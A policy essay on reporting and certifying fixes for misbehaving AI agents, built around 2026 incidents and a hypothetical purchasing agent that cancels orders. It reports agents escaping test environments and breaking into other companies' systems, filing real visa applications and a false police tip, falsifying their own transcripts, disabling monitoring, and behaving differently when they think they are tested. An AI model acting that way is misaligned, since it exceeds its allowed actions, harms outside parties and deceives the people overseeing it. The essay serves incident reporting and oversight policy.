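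UK AISI had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. With a failure rate that high, 13 runs without such actions after a repair would be enough to show an improvement, provided the test was realistic.

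According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organizations disagree about why newer models did better. The possible explanations are improved training and the models' awareness of being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the test as a simulation in its reasoning.

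The public evidence is therefore strongest for the safeguards around the models. It also suggests that newer models behave better, but it does not yet show which training change was responsible or how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Who could certify a repair

The tuning firm knows its model best, but it has an interest in saying the repair worked. Even a company that looks hard for problems can miss them. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10 percent of them as defective, and required each repaired task to pass a new review. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

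An outside reviewer is more credible if it can choose its own tests and publish the results. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic did neither, and METR kept its conclusions, but a favorable certificate is worth less if the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one. METR expects different terms for future work.

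A government institute such as UK AISI could run independent tests of dangerous behavior, though it would need to contain them better than it did in July. It would probably not spend time on missing stock orders.

For the purchasing agent, the tool provider is the best candidate. Once staff have to confirm cancellations, each cancellation they reject is recorded as a failure. The provider could begin with 50 retailers on version 2.2. Together they run 10,000 tasks a day, so they would complete 30,000 in three days. Version 2.1 would have produced about three rejections over that many tasks. If all 5,000 retailers used version 2.2, they would complete 300,000 tasks in about seven hours.

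This works only if staff read what they approve. The provider could check this by occasionally inserting a false cancellation, which it would never carry out, and counting how many staff approve it. The provider earns money from the retailers, so an outside auditor should have access to the counts.

A useful certificate would give the model version, the kinds of tasks tested, the number of runs and failures, and the highest failure rate consistent with those results. It should lapse when someone changes the model, the framework or the tools. A retailer that compressed version 2.2 to run on a cheaper computer would need a new test.

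### Limiting permissions or correcting behavior

Since a behavioral repair is hard to prove, it makes sense to first limit what the agent can do. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise says test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A limit is also much easier to test. The tool provider can check the confirmation step in minutes by trying to cancel an order without approval.

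Limits have weaknesses too. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment its agents escaped, but the agents found flaws nobody knew about. A rule can block only the actions someone has thought to forbid, so a confirmation step for cancellations would not help if the purchasing agent started ordering ten times too much stock. Anthropic argues that models should still behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail, which is a good reason to keep working on behavior as well.

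Limits also have a continuing cost. By the earlier estimates, the confirmation step takes roughly $3,300 of staff time a day. If version 2.2 fails a tenth as often as version 2.1, the step still prevents about $5,000 of losses a day and is worth keeping. It costs more than it saves when there are fewer than about seven unwanted cancellations a day to prevent, or 1 in 150,000 tasks. The tuning firm would need about 450,000 clean runs to show that its model fails that rarely.

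## Duties to report and pools of shared reports

Companies whose agents run on related models could also take warning from the tool provider's record of rejected cancellations, but only if the provider shares it. In ordinary vulnerability disclosure, an outsider finds a weakness and tells the vendor. With a behavioral failure, the developer or deployer often finds out first. It then has to tell the affected parties, its peers, the government and the public about something it would probably prefer to keep quiet.

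### When the company knows first

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test runs. It found three cases in which Claude models had entered other companies' systems without permission. According to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, neither Anthropic nor the three companies had noticed at the time. The companies could not report intrusions they had not noticed, so they depended on Anthropic to search its records and tell them.

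Sometimes the affected party discloses an incident first. According to Straight Arrow's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*, Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into five days before OpenAI confirmed its own role. In the wiki case, outside researchers discovered the problem. Companies therefore need a way to receive reports as well as a duty to make them.

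Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting requirements to the purposes they serve. The purpose of reporting a misbehaving agent depends on who receives the report.

| Who hears | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties | Limit their losses | What the agent did to them and when, even if nobody knows why |
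| Other developers and deployers | Check their own agents | The model version, the trigger and the safeguards that failed |
| Government | Respond to severe harm and enforce the law | Who is responsible, how bad the harm is and what the company is doing about it |
| The public | Judge companies and their products | A factual account once the urgent work is over |

A single report for all four would reach the affected parties too late, because the company would have to finish its investigation first. It would also make the company reluctant to give its peers technical details, since the public would see them too.

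### The false police tip

In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The model wrote on the tip form, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic detected the tip in late September. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

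*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the case to show that several separate delays can follow an incident. Even if the model sent the tip on the last day of July, Anthropic took at least seven weeks to detect it. It then took roughly one to two and a half weeks to tell the police, who criticized the overall delay.

Most reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. With a 72-hour deadline, the police would have heard a week or two sooner, but they would still have had a false lead in their files for most of the summer. Similarly, about two-thirds of the delay in OpenAI's report to the Australian government came before the company found the activity.

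A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Lawmakers could keep that deadline and add a separate duty to monitor, such as reviewing agents' contacts with outside systems every week. This would be better than starting the deadline when the incident happens, because then a company that searched its old records, as Anthropic did, would find itself already in breach.

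In a letter released by Rep. Casar's office, lawmakers asked Anthropic when it learned of its intrusions, when it fully stopped the model's activities and when it first contacted the affected companies. They also asked whether Anthropic had learned of the intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review.

### Information-sharing centers

In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging industries that run critical infrastructure to set up centers for exchanging warnings. Financial firms opened the first of these information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) in 1999, and many other industries followed. If a bank discovers a new kind of attack on its payment system, it can report the attack to its center. The center's staff remove the bank's name, compare the report with others and send a warning to the other members.

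Companies worried that sharing information about cyber threats could lead to lawsuits, antitrust complaints or public release of the information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addressed these fears. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing that follows the act's rules, and it exempts what they give the government from public-records requests.

The act expired at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it through short extensions, one of which ran to September 30, 2026, so a company relying on it has to check whether it is in force. Repeated lapses weaken this kind of protection because a lawyer advising on one report cannot be sure what law will apply to the next.

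The act would probably not help with the purchasing agent anyway. It covers defensive measures and indicators of cyber threats, such as an attacker's methods or network addresses, and an authorized agent canceling an order is neither.

The centers are also divided by industry. If shops, hospitals and restaurants all used the purchasing agent, their reports would go to different centers, and each might receive too few to recognize a pattern. Many small shops would not belong to any center. An AI center like the one in the 2025 AI Action Plan could bring the reports together, if it accepted reports of failures that involve no attack.

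### NASA's aviation reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had descended too early after misunderstanding an instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

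Through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, a pilot who misreads an instruction and drops below the assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, may call the pilot with questions. They then remove details that could identify the pilot, add the report to a public database and send out an alert if the problem seems urgent.

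The pilot gets limited immunity in return. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) learns of the mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license. The immunity applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot filed the report within 10 days. It does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot who has had a violation in the past five years does not qualify.

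*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies reporting in nine industries and calls the NASA system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. Pilots trust NASA partly because it cannot punish them. The paper also finds that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports that learning requires. An industry that wants both may need two systems.

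Aviation also takes reports from many kinds of witnesses. In a longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) note that the FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups of employees, including pilots, dispatchers and technicians. They cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported. Most of these reports come through one main system, but air traffic staff account for another 7 percent and add information to a further 7 percent. A similar system for AI agents could take reports from a retailer's purchasing clerk, a supplier and an engineer at the tuning firm.

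The immunity would be harder to copy. Pilots mainly fear losing their licenses, which the FAA can promise not to take away. A company that reports its agent's misbehavior has more to fear from lawsuits by customers, affected parties and state governments, and no single agency can waive all of those claims.

### What a pool of reports can detect

Pooling reports can greatly shorten the time needed to collect examples of the purchasing agent's errors. At one wrongful cancellation every 50 days, a retailer would need about 500 days to collect ten examples, and only about 12 percent of retailers would see two or more in a 30-day month. A complete pool would receive 100 reports a day and collect ten in less than two and a half hours.

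The pool would still work if most retailers ignored it. If retailers reported only 1 in 20 wrongful cancellations, the pool would receive five reports a day and have ten within two days.

The pool could also detect a change in the failure rate. Suppose a new version of the model fails twice as often. A retailer would go from one wrongful cancellation every 50 days to one every 25, which it could easily mistake for bad luck. With 1 in 20 reported, the pool's weekly total would rise from about 35 to about 70. Under the old version, chance alone would rarely take the total outside the range from 23 to 47, so the increase would be obvious within a week or two. A single retailer would need nearly five years to see 35 wrongful cancellations at the old rate.

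A newspaper article about the problem could also double the number of reports, even if the agent had not changed. To tell whether failures have increased or only reporting has, the pool's operators need to know how many tasks the agents performed and what share of failures people report. The tool provider's count of rejected cancellations would be a useful check, because it does not depend on people filing reports. Every report would also need to include the model version, or the operators could not connect the increase to the update.

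Reporting would cost each retailer very little. If a report takes 15 minutes of staff time at $20 an hour, a retailer that reported all of its roughly seven cancellations a year would spend about $37. If the tuning firm found the flaw a month sooner because of the pool, suppliers would avoid about $1.5 million in losses. But the retailer would receive almost none of that benefit, and its report would be a written admission that its agent had harmed a supplier.

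### The SAFE draft

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than 120 member organizations, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a pool of reports on incidents involving AI agents. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat drafted the proposal. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that companies now often investigate such incidents internally and keep the lessons to themselves. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and publish guidance, including tests and detection rules that other companies could reuse.

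Members would report an incident if an AI system did any of the following, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*:

- accessed or exploited another organization's system without authorization
- breached confidential information
- kept probing a live system after its operator suspected that this was unauthorized

They would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence such as traces, permissions and credentials. The draft adds that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". An agent's belief that it was in a simulation might explain an incident, but the company would still have to report it. This rule would cover the incidents in which Claude models attacked real companies during security exercises.

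The draft sets different deadlines for different audiences. Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios gives the others.

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
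| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

This arrangement lets a company warn the affected parties before it knows the cause and withhold sensitive details from the public. But SAFE has no formal safe harbor, so a plaintiff could still try to obtain a member's report for use in court. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. That may be true of the alliance's members, many of which sell security products and already exchange warnings about attackers. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had disclosed the most serious incidents by the time the draft came out, were not members.

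Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder and says that SAFE follows the NASA system. The two are separate in aviation, where NASA relies mainly on what people write about their own mistakes and accident investigators use the recorders. SAFE would ask for both a confidential report and preserved traces, which could make its evidence better than NASA's. The traces would also make reports riskier for the companies that file them, and SAFE lacks the immunity that persuades pilots to report to NASA.

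SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited readers to comment on it. Its deadlines bind no one until members adopt it. Even after adoption, it would probably not cover the purchasing agent's cancellations, because the retailers authorized the agent to use the tool server.

### Legal duties to report

According to Wei and Heim, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. China's rules mainly cover illegal content. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

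The EU's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Another article applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

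In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach |
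| EU general-purpose code | Developers of the most capable models that have signed the code | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
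| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |
| October 2026 US guidance | Mainly organizations training or testing highly capable agents | A "control incident" or near miss | Not binding |

The first row matters little for now because the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The general-purpose duties already apply, and GovAI says that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion.

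American reporting rules can be slow to take effect. A 2022 law will require critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, but Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, found that key details were still uncertain that September. The White House is trying to move faster on AI. In October, according to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a way to do so.

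### What counts as a control incident

The October guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. An incident can qualify even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The same event can also be a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company without being told to.

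Hoefer describes a case that fits only the new definition. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

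The definition also fits the purchasing agent better than the older federal one. The guidance lists unauthorized financial transactions among its examples, and cancelling an order without being asked is close to that. A single cancellation might not be "significant", but 100 a day from one model could be.

Under the guidance, an action does not count as uninstructed if an attacker's planted instruction caused it. A cancellation caused by hidden text in an invoice would therefore be a different kind of incident from one that the model caused on its own. The distinction is sensible once investigators know the cause, but a company has to report before then. Reporting forms should let the company list the cause as unknown and correct the entry later.

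Near misses also count if they created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A failed attempt to cancel an order could therefore be useful evidence, even though the supplier lost nothing. According to Hoefer, the guidance provides channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

### Why California did not require a report

GovAI reports that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

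- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them without authorization, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

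The agents injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer to applying, because the agents escaped their test environment and some of them falsified entries in their own transcripts. But the state would have had to show that they deceived OpenAI to evade its controls, and that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

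The law was written for disasters, and by that standard the officials' reading is reasonable. But people often learn from smaller failures that a disaster is possible. The United crew's near miss in 1974 harmed nobody, so a threshold based on deaths would have excluded it.

The purchasing agent is much further from the threshold. At $50,000 a day, its cancellations would take about 55 years to cause $1 billion in losses, and the law would probably treat each cancellation as a separate incident anyway.

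### Liability and candor

California sued OpenAI over the intrusion on November 16, although the state had not required a report of it. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and of misleading people about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices at issue. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

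According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's own October report that agents the company used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies will notice that a candid report can become evidence. Hoefer makes the same point about reports in general, because a good one records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew.

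The suit could also encourage reporting. A company that hides an incident may look worse in court than one that disclosed it promptly, especially if outsiders discover it first, as happened to OpenAI with the German wiki. But this pressure is strongest when discovery is likely. Nobody outside Anthropic had noticed its first three intrusions, and a more cautious company might have chosen not to review its old test runs.

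Underreporting could be very large. According to an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the intrusion one of "80 known incidents". *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. The researchers' numbers are guesses, and many of the escapes may have been harmless. A pool of reports can reveal patterns even when only 1 in 20 failures reaches it, but it is little help with failures that companies never look for.

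A narrow safe harbor would help: a company that promptly reported an inadvertent failure could be exempt from fines for it, and courts could refuse to admit the report as evidence. Affected parties could still sue using their own evidence, so a supplier could recover $500 for a cancelled order. The protection should not cover deliberate or reckless conduct, or incidents that cause serious injury, much as pilots' immunity does not cover crimes and accidents.

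### OpenAI's promised framework

When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki posts in September, it said it would share a framework for disclosing misalignment "in upcoming weeks", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. It also said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide. In November, an OpenAI spokesperson included creating a framework in a list of the company's steps since the Hugging Face intrusion, but said its purpose was to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals.

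Identifying such behavior is necessary, but the wiki's operator also needed a commitment that it would be told. A useful framework would specify which events require a notice, who receives it and how soon the company must send it. OpenAI could adopt such a framework faster than a legislature can pass a law, and could include events far below California's threshold. But OpenAI could also change the rules after an embarrassing incident. An outside evaluator with access to the company's internal incident list could check whether it had followed the rules.

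### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September brief reviews the rules in US states and the EU and recommends seven changes:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator.
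5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbors that reward early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would bring the Hugging Face intrusion and the visa applications within the rules, since both came from tests. They would also produce many more reports. If frontier companies really had thousands of escapes in one summer, an agency that received a full report on each would soon have a backlog like the one at the National Vulnerability Database. Companies could report minor near misses as monthly totals and write full reports only for serious failures or new kinds of failure.

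The last recommendation addresses a general weakness of reporting systems, which is that a company can file its report on time and change nothing. The tuning firm, for example, could report the cancellations, promise a corrected model and then move its engineers to another product. If it had to report again after 90 days, as the SAFE draft proposes, the agency could at least see that version 2.1 was still the latest.

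### Small deployers and open-weight models

Most of these rules apply to companies that train very large models. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its most capable category if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and California's threshold is 10^26. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a firm that tunes someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. A firm that tunes a model to handle purchasing would use a tiny fraction of that.

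The original developer might be large enough to have a duty to report, but it cannot see what the retailers' copies do. Matias and Zhang make a similar criticism of New York's law and argue that thresholds should instead reflect an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also think the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend systems that make reporting less burdensome.

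Extending the duty to all 5,000 retailers would be a poor solution. Each shop would have to learn the rules, recognize the event and file a form about a $500 loss. Many would not do it, and enforcement would cost more than the orders are worth.

Placing the duty on companies that serve many deployers would be more practical. The tool provider already counts rejected cancellations for all 5,000 retailers. The law could require it to report once rejections linked to one model version passed 100 in a week, which would happen on about the first day. The threshold would depend on the total harm, so no single cancellation would have to be serious. Retailers and suppliers could still report to the pool voluntarily.

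Such a rule would need a clear division of responsibility, which does not exist yet. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work.

Tool providers would still be unable to report on some agents. If a retailer ran an open-weight model on its own computer and the agent cancelled orders by email, no tool provider would have a count of the cancellations. The pool would then depend on suppliers to report them, and the suppliers might not know that an agent had sent the emails.
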